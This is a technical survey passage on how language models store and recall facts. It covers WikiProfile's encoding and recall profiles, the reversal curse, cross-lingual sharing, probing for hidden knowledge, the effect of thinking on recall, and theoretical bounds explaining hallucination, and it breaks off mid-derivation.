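WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted from Wikipedia. One of them is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Each fact comes with ten tasks:

- Two tasks test encoding. One gives the model the opening of the article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asks it to continue. The other gives nearly the same text, followed by a question about the name.
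- Four short questions test knowledge. Two are direct and ask who the bassist was. Two are reverse questions and ask which band he formed. One question of each pair stays close to the article's wording, and the other sounds more like an ordinary user.
- The last four are multiple-choice versions of the short questions.

If a web search suggested more than one right answer to any of a fact's questions, the researchers dropped the fact. They gave each task eight times to 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families, with and without thinking, and collected about 4.5 million responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them. The grade for a question $q$ is

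$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct responses and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. Vague answers and refusals don't count. A model that answers correctly five times, wrongly twice and declines once gets 5/7, or 0.71.

The cut-off is 0.5, which a model must exceed on either encoding task to encode a fact, and on all four short questions to know it. Calderon and colleagues always test encoding without thinking, because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts. Together, these tests give every fact one of five profiles:

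1. Direct recall: the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
2. Recall with thinking: the model encodes the fact but knows it only when it thinks first.
3. Recall failure: the model encodes the fact but doesn't know it even with thinking.
4. Encoding failure: the model neither encodes nor knows the fact.
5. Inference without encoding: the model fails the encoding tasks but knows the fact with thinking, perhaps by working it out.

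The results for five of the models, in per cent of facts, were:

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
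| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts, and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, they still failed to recall 11 to 12%.

Larger Gemma models appear to recall a greater share of the facts they encode. In Calderon and colleagues' data, direct recall rises from 6% of encoded facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 24% in the 4-billion one and 47% in the 27-billion one. The smallest model has few recall failures only because it encodes so little. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve its recall.

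### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, with about a hundred words of context, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four short questions correctly. These rules would produce a gap between facts encoded and facts known even if every task and question were equally hard. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each one, and the results are independent. It would encode $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of the facts and know $0.9^4 = 66\%$, which is similar to the results for the strongest models.

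The results are not really independent, since a model that can answer one wording of a question can usually answer the other. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. So it failed to recall about 35% of its encoded facts if all four answers are required, but only 17% if we count the direct questions alone. Roughly half of the reported gap therefore comes from also requiring the reverse direction. The direct questions have the same answer as the encoding tasks, so 17% is a fairer estimate of how often GPT-5 can produce a name in context but not in reply to a short question.

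Wording probably has little effect. Calderon and colleagues compared the two wordings in 104 statistical tests, across all the models and question types, and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. However, they compared overall success rates, which would be the same if a model failed on some facts with one wording and on an equal number of different facts with the other.

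The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the researchers raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.99, so the lower cut-off doesn't explain the gap either.

It is harder to rule out that the context helps a model guess. The researchers selected answers that should be hard to guess, and the smallest Gemma encoded only 14% of the facts with the same context, so the text alone rarely reveals the answer. But a stronger model may infer more from the same clues. Testing the models on articles about events after their training would show how often this happens.

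Context can also make up for weak storage. In Chughtai and colleagues' additive account of recall, a prompt that mentions Glasgow, 1985 and the other band members could raise the score for Paterson in several ways at once. Calderon and colleagues' framework would then count the fact as encoded, even if the model stored it too weakly to produce it from a short question. "Recall failure" therefore covers both weakly stored facts and well-stored ones that the question fails to elicit. More training on a weakly stored fact should help, even though the framework classes the failure as a problem of access.

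Models most often fail to recall a stored fact when the fact is rare. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Of all the facts, encoded or not, it recalled about 60% of the rare ones and 84% of the popular ones, and encoding accounts for only 5 of those 24 percentage points. The gap in recall was also much larger than the gap in encoding for nine other models, but not for the three smallest Gemma models.

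The researchers infer that storage is no longer the main problem with rare facts in the strongest models. That holds if passing an encoding task means that a fact is stored well enough. But popularity still affects storage, since encoding failures were eleven times as common among rare facts as among popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%). Many of the rare facts that passed may have been stored only just well enough to pass.

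### The reversal curse

Some models can state a fact in one direction but not in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb. It identified a parent 79% of the time, yielding 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right for only 33% of these pairs. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

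Part of this drop may have other causes. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, although the researchers found the same asymmetry in Llama base models, which had no such training. There is also far more text about Tom Cruise than about his mother.

Invented facts avoid both problems. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could not then correctly answer who had composed *Abyssal Melodies*. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a later study of the same data, found that the right name was no more likely than a random one. The failure occurred at every model size tested, and varying the training data did not fix it.

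A linear associative memory fails in the same way. Suppose that training on the sentence about Hawthorne adds a single term to a matrix, with $e_H$ as the vector for looking up Hawthorne and $u_M$ as the vector that produces *Abyssal Melodies* as an answer:

$$W = u_M e_H^\top$$

Looking up Hawthorne gives $We_H = u_M$, the right answer. Looking up the composition gives

$$W e_M = (e_H \cdot e_M)\,u_M$$

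which is close to zero, because the two lookup vectors barely overlap. What little remains points to the composition itself, not to Hawthorne. To answer the reverse question, the matrix would need a second term, $u_H e_M^\top$, and nothing in the training sentence adds one. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer. After training on forward statements only, the block of weights that would have to hold the reverse facts is zero.

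Next-word training is one reason the second term is missing. The model predicts *Abyssal Melodies* with Hawthorne's name already in the context, but it never has to predict the name from the composition. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. Fine-tuning Llama with an objective that let it use words on both sides of the text it was predicting raised its accuracy on one reversal task by about 70 percentage points.

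In a controlled setting, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) ruled out another possible cause, that models don't understand that "composed" and "was composed by" describe the same relation. When the training data presented facts in both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical.

The reversal curse persists even in models trained on most of the web. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to Zipf's law, by which a few items are very common and most are rare. Popular facts appear in both orders, but a rare fact may appear in only one. The proposed remedy is to train on each text twice, once normally and once with the order reversed but names left intact. For the same amount of computation, this gave far better results on reversal tasks than ordinary training.

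### Recognising an answer and producing it

A model that overcomes the reversal curse might store each fact once, in a form that works in both directions, or store it twice, once for each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for evidence of either. They trained models on many facts in both directions and on some only forwards, then tested the forward-only facts in reverse. Models trained to predict the next word scored close to 0%.

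Two other kinds of training did better. The first was filling in blanks, as BERT does. In the second, the model predicted each sentence word by word after seeing a copy of it with some words hidden. The scores for the reverse questions, in per cent, were:

| Facts | Filling in blanks | Next word, after a copy with blanks | Either method, first item never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple invented facts | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
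| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

For the results in the last column, the blanks never covered the item that comes first in the forward statement, so the models never had to predict Hawthorne from *Abyssal Melodies*. They failed completely. The methods therefore apparently work by making the model practise the reverse question.

The hidden state for a fact also remained far from the hidden state for its reverse. In the models trained with the second method, a linear classifier could not distinguish the difference between the states for a fact and its reverse from the difference between the states for two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues think the models store the two directions as separate entries, though they cannot rule out a nonlinear connection.

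WikiProfile seems to show the opposite. In the multiple-choice version, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. GPT-5 scored 9 points lower on reverse questions than on direct ones when it had to produce the answer itself, but no lower when it could choose from a list. In a summary from August 2026, Calderon and colleagues call the reversal curse a recall problem, because the models can recognise answers to reverse questions that they cannot produce.

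Their conclusion does not follow, because a multiple-choice question contains both parts of the fact. Given Paterson's name and a list that includes Love and Money, a model can recall the band's members, find Paterson among them and choose that option. This uses only the forward direction. The wrong options may also have been easier to rule out. One of them, in the reverse question about Paterson, is Friends Again, which appears in the question as the other members' former band.

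The WikiProfile results are therefore compatible with a separate entry for each direction. GPT-5 failed in both directions on only about 8% of its encoded facts, compared with 9% in the direct direction only and 18% in the reverse only. If both directions depended on a single stored item, we would expect more of the failures to coincide. When the model can state a fact in only one direction, it has stored the fact in that sense, but it may have stored nothing that answers the question in the other direction.

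The gap between directions is also far smaller in WikiProfile than in the experiment with celebrities. Wikipedia facts often appear elsewhere on the web in reverse order, and the benchmark's reverse questions sometimes include extra details to make the answer unique. For example, a question about which film premiered at a festival also names the director.

### Facts learned in one language only

Changing the language of a question can have a similar effect. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They trained models from scratch on two languages and inserted texts about each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions in both languages.

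For questions in language A, they fitted the accuracy on each fact as

$$\text{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of texts in the two languages. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ measures how much one text in language B is worth, compared with one in A. If 100 texts in A raised accuracy by 10 points and 100 texts in B raised it by 1 point, the ratio would be 10%.

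In models with 360 million parameters, the ratio averaged over both directions was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 5.9%, so a text in the other language was worth only about a seventeenth of one in the language of the question. These ratios are approximate because accuracy does not rise in a straight line with the number of texts.

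To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues made a second "language" by replacing every English token with a new one. Grammar, culture and content were the same, but the ratio was about zero (-2.6%) and did not improve at 7 billion parameters. The model had learned two similar sets of token vectors without connecting the matching words. When the researchers forced matching tokens to share half of their vectors, the ratio rose to 82.7%, but sharing a fifth gave only 8.6%.

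In an associative memory, the English and Arabic spellings of the name Cultramive would have unrelated lookup vectors, so a fact stored under one is not available under the other. Gaber and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing each Arabic word with an English equivalent from a dictionary before training. That raised the ratio for English and Arabic to as much as 12.6%, a large improvement but still far from full sharing. Commercial models train on much more text, including pages that mix languages, and may connect languages better than these models did.

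Some of these gaps have causes other than separate storage. *PolyFact* (2026) cites studies in which the model seems to have the fact in a form shared between languages, but fails to get from the question to that form, or from that form to the right words in the language of the answer. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that prompting models to go through other languages improved their answers about facts found mainly in one language. This prompting also helped with facts that appeared in the language of the question, so the models had stored facts that ordinary prompts in that language failed to elicit.

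### Answers that a model never gives

WikiProfile detects stored facts by changing the prompt. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues looked for them in the hidden states of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, because these have too many possible answers for guessing to work well. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and sampled 1,000 more from its probability distribution. For 64% of the questions, the listed correct answer was not among these, so they added it.

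If $A$ is the set of correct answers, $B$ the set of incorrect ones and $S$ the method of scoring them, their measure of how well a model knows a fact is

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a, b) \in A \times B \text{ with } S(a) > S(b)}{|A|\,|B|}$$

One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. For six of the candidate answers, Gemma's probability and the probe's score were:

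| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. Ranking the answers by probability puts "Volvo" above three of the incorrect answers but below the fourth, "BMW", and puts "Volvo Buses" below all four, so $K = 3/8$. Ranking them by the probe's score puts both correct answers above every incorrect one, so $K = 8/8$. Asking the model whether each answer is correct, and ranking the answers by its probability of agreeing, gives $K = 5/8$.

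The probe's average lead of 40% over the best measure based on output probabilities is a relative difference, not 40 percentage points.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the listed correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had never produced it. "Volvo Buses" is one such answer, but the model did sometimes produce "Volvo", which is equally correct. The share was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that no correct answer in any form had appeared and that the listed answer had a probability below 0.01.

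Such answers limit what repeated sampling can achieve. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the listed correct answer to the candidates, the highest-scoring answer was right 32.0% of the time, but that method requires already having the correct answer.

### Whether the probe adds knowledge

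The probe was trained on questions and answers, so it might have learned some facts from them. Gekhman and colleagues used 2,000 training questions that the model had answered correctly, each with the right answer and one wrong answer. They removed any question that also appeared in the test. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that nobody appeared as a husband or wife in one set and as the answer in the other. The probe is a linear classifier, and halving its training data hardly changed the results. It can't have learned from these examples which company makes a particular bus.

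The probe could still have learned what right answers tend to look like. Every right answer in its training data matched the database's form exactly, while the wrong answers came from sampling at a setting that makes unusual outputs more common. A probe that gave higher scores to names in the database's style would also give higher scores to the correct answers that the researchers added. In the Volvo example, giving higher scores to answers that repeat a word from the question would be enough to produce the perfect score.

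Zhong, Friedman and Chen found that tuned prompts could get right answers even from a network with random parameters. A similar control, with a probe trained on a random network's hidden states, would show how much of the 40% comes from such patterns. The result on answers that the model never gave is probably the hardest to explain this way. The probe's training favoured answers to which the model assigns high probability, so the probe should have scored these answers lower.

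Even if the probe adds no information of its own, it has an advantage over the model because it reads the hidden state after the model has processed the question and the candidate answer together. As in a multiple-choice question, the name "Volvo Buses" can help retrieve facts about the company, including which buses it makes. The probe may therefore be using an association from the company to the bus, whereas answering the question requires one from the bus to the company. The gap, which the researchers call "hidden knowledge", would then reflect real information about the fact, but not necessarily information that could produce the answer.

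$K$ can also be high when the probe isn't confident. The probe assigned a probability of only 0.465 to "Volvo Buses" being correct.

### How thinking helps recall

Thinking helps models recall facts that need no calculation, such as a founding date or a spouse. In WikiProfile, models trained to think recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without thinking, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. With thinking, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Why thinking helps here is less obvious than in arithmetic, where it lets a model write down intermediate results. One possible reason is that when a reverse question asks for a band, a model can write down several bands and check each one in the forward direction.

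Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied three models whose thinking they could turn on and off, so the parameters were the same in both cases. They sampled 100 answers for each of 2,000 questions and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If $c$ of the $n = 100$ answers are right, this is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

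If two of 100 answers are right, a single answer picked at random has a 2% chance of being right, and ten have a 19% chance of including at least one right answer. If thinking only made already likely answers more likely, its advantage should shrink as $k$, the number of answers picked, grows. The advantage usually persisted or widened, so thinking also produced right answers that the models almost never gave without it.

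More attempts produce more lucky guesses, and thinking might help only by making the answers more varied. Calderon and colleagues tested this by counting how often a model answered the same question correctly. Models trained to think became more consistent, which variety alone would not explain. When the researchers merely prompted Gemma models to reason step by step, the models answered more questions correctly at least once, but fewer reliably. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that thinking helped more with complicated questions than with simple ones, although they had fewer than 100 complicated questions.

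They then tested whether the content of the thinking matters. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy for a single answer rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so length itself matters. Each extra token gives the model another position at which to process the question, even if the text is meaningless. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit increased with length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

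With its normal thinking, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions. Meaningless text therefore gave most of the benefit of normal thinking for a single answer, but fell further behind when the model had many attempts.

In a second experiment, the researchers extracted the facts the model wrote while thinking. They removed any that only repeated the question or gave away the answer, then put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking over many attempts, and clearly more than meaningless text of the same length did.

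When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered Jitari Malla without thinking first. It correctly answered Birendra when the prompt included a list of the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when the prompt included meaningless text instead. Recalling related facts seems to make the missing one easier to retrieve. Some lists may also have helped by ruling out wrong answers, as this one did, or by mentioning the right name in another context. When the researchers removed every mention of the answer, the benefit shrank but did not disappear.

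The model can also get these intermediate facts wrong. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini check each one with a web search. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the intermediate facts were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of this difference arises because hard questions lead to more mistakes in both the thinking and the answer. The researchers therefore compared different attempts at the same question. Answers that followed a false fact were still right less often, but the difference was much smaller. Even this remaining difference may have another cause, since something else in an attempt could lead to both the false fact and the wrong answer. But false text in a prompt can change an answer. Hernandez and colleagues got GPT-J to repeat false capitals from a prompt even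 though it had stored the correct ones. A false statement that the model wrote itself is also part of the context, and attention heads can copy from it.

The researchers also estimated how much accuracy on SimpleQA Verified would improve if the model kept only its better attempts. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 30.2% when it kept only attempts that mentioned any facts, and to 31.3% when it kept only those whose facts were all correct. A model working from its parameters alone could not make the second selection, because checking the facts depends on the web search.

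## Why errors take the form of plausible falsehoods

Suppose a model has stored nothing about a person's birthday and must continue the words "was born on". In the training text, a date nearly always follows. If all 365 dates are equally likely, the best prediction gives each a probability of 1/365, for a loss of $\ln 365$, or 5.9. A model that gave 99% of the probability to "an unknown date" and spread the rest evenly over the 365 dates would have a loss of 10.5 whenever the text did give a date. Next-word training therefore favours naming a date, even though such a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365.

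A model would learn to admit ignorance at a given point in a text only if writers often did so there. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No true continuation exists, but writers who start a sentence this way rarely go on to say that they have no idea. Kalai and Vempala proved that a model that predicts text well must produce falsehoods at a certain rate, even if its training text contains none.

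### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues extended this proof by comparing the task of generating valid statements with the task of judging whether a statement is valid. Let $V$ be the set of plausible statements that are valid and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Statement $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in the training text, which contains no errors, and the model generates it with probability $\hat{p}(x)$. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a statement in $E$.

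The judging task is called Is-It-Valid, or IIV. Half of its test statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from $E$. Any language model can serve as the judge if we accept each statement whose probability $\hat{p}(x)$ is above $1/|E|$ and reject the others. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements that this judge gets wrong, then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$$

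where $A$ is the set of accepted statements.

The proof bounds the judge's two kinds of mistake. Because the test is half valid statements and half errors, $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of errors that the judge accepts plus the share of valid statements that it rejects. The model generates each accepted error with probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of errors accepted is at most the model's probability of generating one of them. The share of valid statements rejected is $1 - p(A)$, which is at most $\delta$ more than $1 - \hat{p}(A)$, the model's probability of generating something that the judge rejects. That probability is split between rejected errors and rejected valid statements, and the valid statements have at most $1/|E|$ each, so at most $|V|/|E|$ together. Adding these bounds gives the inequality.

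The term $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more plausible falsehoods than truths, as with birthdays. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model generates the statements in $A$ and how often they appear in the training text. If the two differ, scaling all the model's probabilities for these statements slightly up or down would lower its loss, so training should leave $\delta$ small. A model doesn't need any knowledge to be calibrated in this sense, since one that gives every date a probability of 1/365 has a $\delta$ of zero.

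The inequality holds whatever the reason for the bad judgements. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two before it. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after each. If these are the only two prompts, equally common, and the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", the model is wrong at least half the time. The same reasoning applies to facts that were in a model's training data but that it stored too inexactly to recognise.

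### Facts stated only once

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues could calculate the error rate from the training text. Suppose the text contains $N$ examples, each a question with an answer or with "I don't know". Let $s$ be the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by $N$. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the bound for birthdays is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

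with a probability of at least 99%. If $s$ is 20% and there are 100 million examples, the two middle terms come to 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18.0% of birthday questions wrong. With only a million examples, the guarantee drops to 7.7%. The researchers also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate, for 100 million examples, is at most 20.1%, so the lower bound is nearly as high as it could be.

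A learner that memorises every birthday it has seen, even those it has seen only once, and guesses at random for the others will make errors only about people whose birthdays it has not seen. The birthdays that appear once matter because they can be used to estimate how often such people will come up, by a method that Alan Turing devised. If a fifth of the examples in a large random sample are about someone who occurs only once, then about a fifth of future examples will be about someone who has not occurred at all.

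The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, proves that a model can't do better for these people. The training text contains no information about their birthdays, so we can treat the dates as if they were drawn at random after training. The model's judgements about them will therefore be wrong half the time on average, whatever they are, and the inequality doubles that rate.

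In the theorem, $s$ is the number of birthdays that appear exactly once divided by the number of examples, not the number of people, so to get an error rate of about 20%, a fifth of the *statements* must be about people whose birthday appears only once. Kalai and colleagues summarise this loosely when they write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. If 20 of every 100 people in the text have their birthday stated once and the other 80 have it stated five times each, there are 420 statements and $s$ is only 4.8%. If the other 80 had theirs stated twice, $s$ would be 11%.

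The argument also assumes that birthdays are random, so the model can't work them out from other information, and that the training text contains no errors. The questions must cover the same people, in the same proportions, as the training text. If users ask about obscure people more often than the text mentions them, the error rate will be higher. Finally, a calibrated model produces "I don't know" exactly as often as it appears in the training text, which for birthdays is hardly ever.

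Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control completely. They used bigram models, which generate each item based only on the previous one, and trained them on lists that each gave a film's title, two actors, director, genre and year. As the share of films that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. This is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

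They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by counting some training examples twice. Doing this for about 6% of the examples halved the rate of false statements in some cases. In T5-small, a small transformer fine-tuned on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut the rate by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, however, repetition near the end made hallucination worse, and only repetition at the start reduced it, by 8 to 10%. The models also generated the measured text without being asked a question. A model can lower its rate of false statements in such text by repeating a few familiar facts more often, which would not help a user who asks about someone else.

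Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, considered models that make statements not found in their training text. If a model can't tell which of these unseen statements are true, and one in 365 of them is, then on average 364 of every 365 new statements it makes will be false, whether it spreads its probability over many statements or concentrates it on one. In this framework, only a model that never goes beyond its training statements avoids hallucination entirely. But the framework assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which excludes everything a model can infer. For example, a model that has learned arithmetic can correctly add two numbers that never appeared together in its training text.

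Kalai and Vempala make a similar exception. Most published papers appear in many places, such as publication lists and the bibliographies of other papers, so few references should occur only once in the training data. Their theorem therefore gives no statistical reason for models to invent references, although models often do. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause.

### Falsehoods without any unseen facts

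Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a setting with no unseen facts. The training text contains every true statement, everything else counts as false, and the model can reject any claim. It only has to remember which claims were in the training text, a task known as membership testing. Programmers often do this with a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that recognises everything on a list but also accepts some things that are not on it.

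Suppose there are $n$ facts among $u$ possible claims, with $u$ much larger than $n$. The memory must accept all the facts and may also accept a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the false claims. Any one state of the memory then accepts about $\varepsilon u$ claims. It can serve for any list whose $n$ facts all lie among those claims, which is true of about $\varepsilon^n$ of all possible lists. To cover every list, the memory needs at least $(1/\varepsilon)^n$ states, or

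$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \text{ bits per fact.}$$

With 3 bits per fact, the memory accepts one false claim in eight. For a birthday, this is like dividing the year into eight groups of dates and storing only which group contains the right one. The memory then accepts every date in that group, including about 45 of the 364 wrong ones. With 12 bits, it accepts one false claim in 4,096, or about 0.09 wrong dates per person.

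The second figure applies only when the memory must also reject claims about countless people outside the stored list, as a language model must when a question contains an unfamiliar or invented name. If we already had a complete list of people and knew that each had one birthday, a table of dates would need only 8.5 bits per person and would contain no errors.

Guo and Li's theorem covers confidence scores as well as yes-or-no decisions. Let $P$ be the distribution of the model's scores for true claims and $Q$ the distribution for false ones. As facts become rare among the possible claims, the minimum memory per fact approaches

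$$\min_{P,\,Q}\; D(P \,\|\, Q)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with logarithms to base 2, and the minimum is over all pairs of distributions that keep the errors within chosen limits. Full recall with yes-or-no answers is the simplest case. $P$ puts all its probability on "accept" and $Q$ puts $\varepsilon$ there, so the divergence is $1 \times \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, as before.

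When cross-entropy loss measures the errors, the best use of a limited memory gives all facts the same high score. Most false claims get a score of zero, but the rest, which Guo and Li call the hallucination channel, get the same score as the facts. A false claim with an intermediate score, which no fact has, would add to the loss without saving any memory, so the best solution lowers that score to zero. The model is therefore as confident about the claims in the channel as about the facts, and no threshold can separate them.

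When a model's memory is limited, it can give a wrong claim the same score as a right one. The argument about unseen facts does not explain this. A calibrated model that has no information about a birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, so even when it outputs a wrong date, its probabilities reflect that lack of information.

### What rejecting false claims costs in recall

A memory can accept fewer false claims if it may also reject some true ones. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, whose authors include Guo, give a formula for the exchange. If the memory holds $R$ bits per fact and accepts a share $\alpha$ of the facts, it must accept at least

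$$2^{-(R + h(\alpha))/\alpha}$$

of the false claims. The function $h$ is the one in Wang and colleagues' bound on inexact storage, and it equals 0 at $\alpha = 1$ and 1 at $\alpha = 0.5$. With 3 bits per fact, this gives:

| Facts accepted (%) | False claims accepted, at least (%) | Wrong birthdays per person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 45.5 |
| 90 | 6.9 | 25.2 |
| 75 | 3.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 1.4 |
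| 25 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

Giving up half the facts could reduce the false claims by a factor of 32. However, raising the threshold isn't enough to get this improvement if the model already uses its memory in the way that minimises cross-entropy loss. The facts and the claims in the channel then have the same score, so a higher threshold rejects all of them or none, and the model would have to store the facts differently to improve.

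### Random strings and book numbers

To test the theory, Guo and Li made up 15,145 "facts", each a random string of 15 letters, and trained two-layer transformers to tell them from other random strings. The models had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. They gave most false strings a score near zero but scored some as high as the facts, as the theory predicts. However, when the training loss gave less weight to the facts, the scores of both kinds of string spread out instead of gathering at the two points the theory predicts.

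The models used their memory fairly efficiently. The divergence between their scores for true and false strings was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. They stored close to 2 bits per parameter, as Allen-Zhu and Li had found with biographies. In the model with one parameter per fact, that is about 2 bits per fact, so by the formula one false string in four would get the same score as the facts. Giving the facts more weight improved recall but made the models accept many more false strings.

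In a second experiment, Guo and Li trained small adapters for a pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 facts, either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic publisher codes, so the model could not reject them for looking wrong. In all twelve runs, the divergence was 14 to 22% above the minimum. Pretraining made the model learn faster, but the model came no closer to the minimum on ISBNs than on random numbers. The adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter, so the memory a model uses for a set of facts can be much smaller than its number of parameters suggests.

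These experiments are good evidence for the theorem but less direct evidence about chatbots. The models' training data included false strings labelled as such, which ordinary next-word training does not provide. The models also only classified strings, whereas a chatbot has to produce an answer. The researchers deliberately kept the memory small, and whether a large model has as little memory available for a given kind of fact depends on how much else it has learned.

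### Rules and facts in one budget

Xu and colleagues examined how that other learning affects the memory for facts. They imagine a world made of arbitrary facts, such as who Alice's father is, and rules that combine them, such as that a father's mother is a grandmother. If $W$ stands for the trained parameters and $S$ for the training text, the information that the parameters hold about the text splits into three parts:

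$$I(W;S) = I(W;\text{rules}) + I(W;\text{facts} \mid \text{rules}) + I(W;\text{selection} \mid \text{all facts})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The last part is information about which statements happened to be in the training text. It doesn't help distinguish true statements from false ones, because it remains after all the facts and rules are known.

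If the total can't exceed $C$ bits and the model recalls all $n$ arbitrary facts, then in the limit where facts are rare among possible claims,

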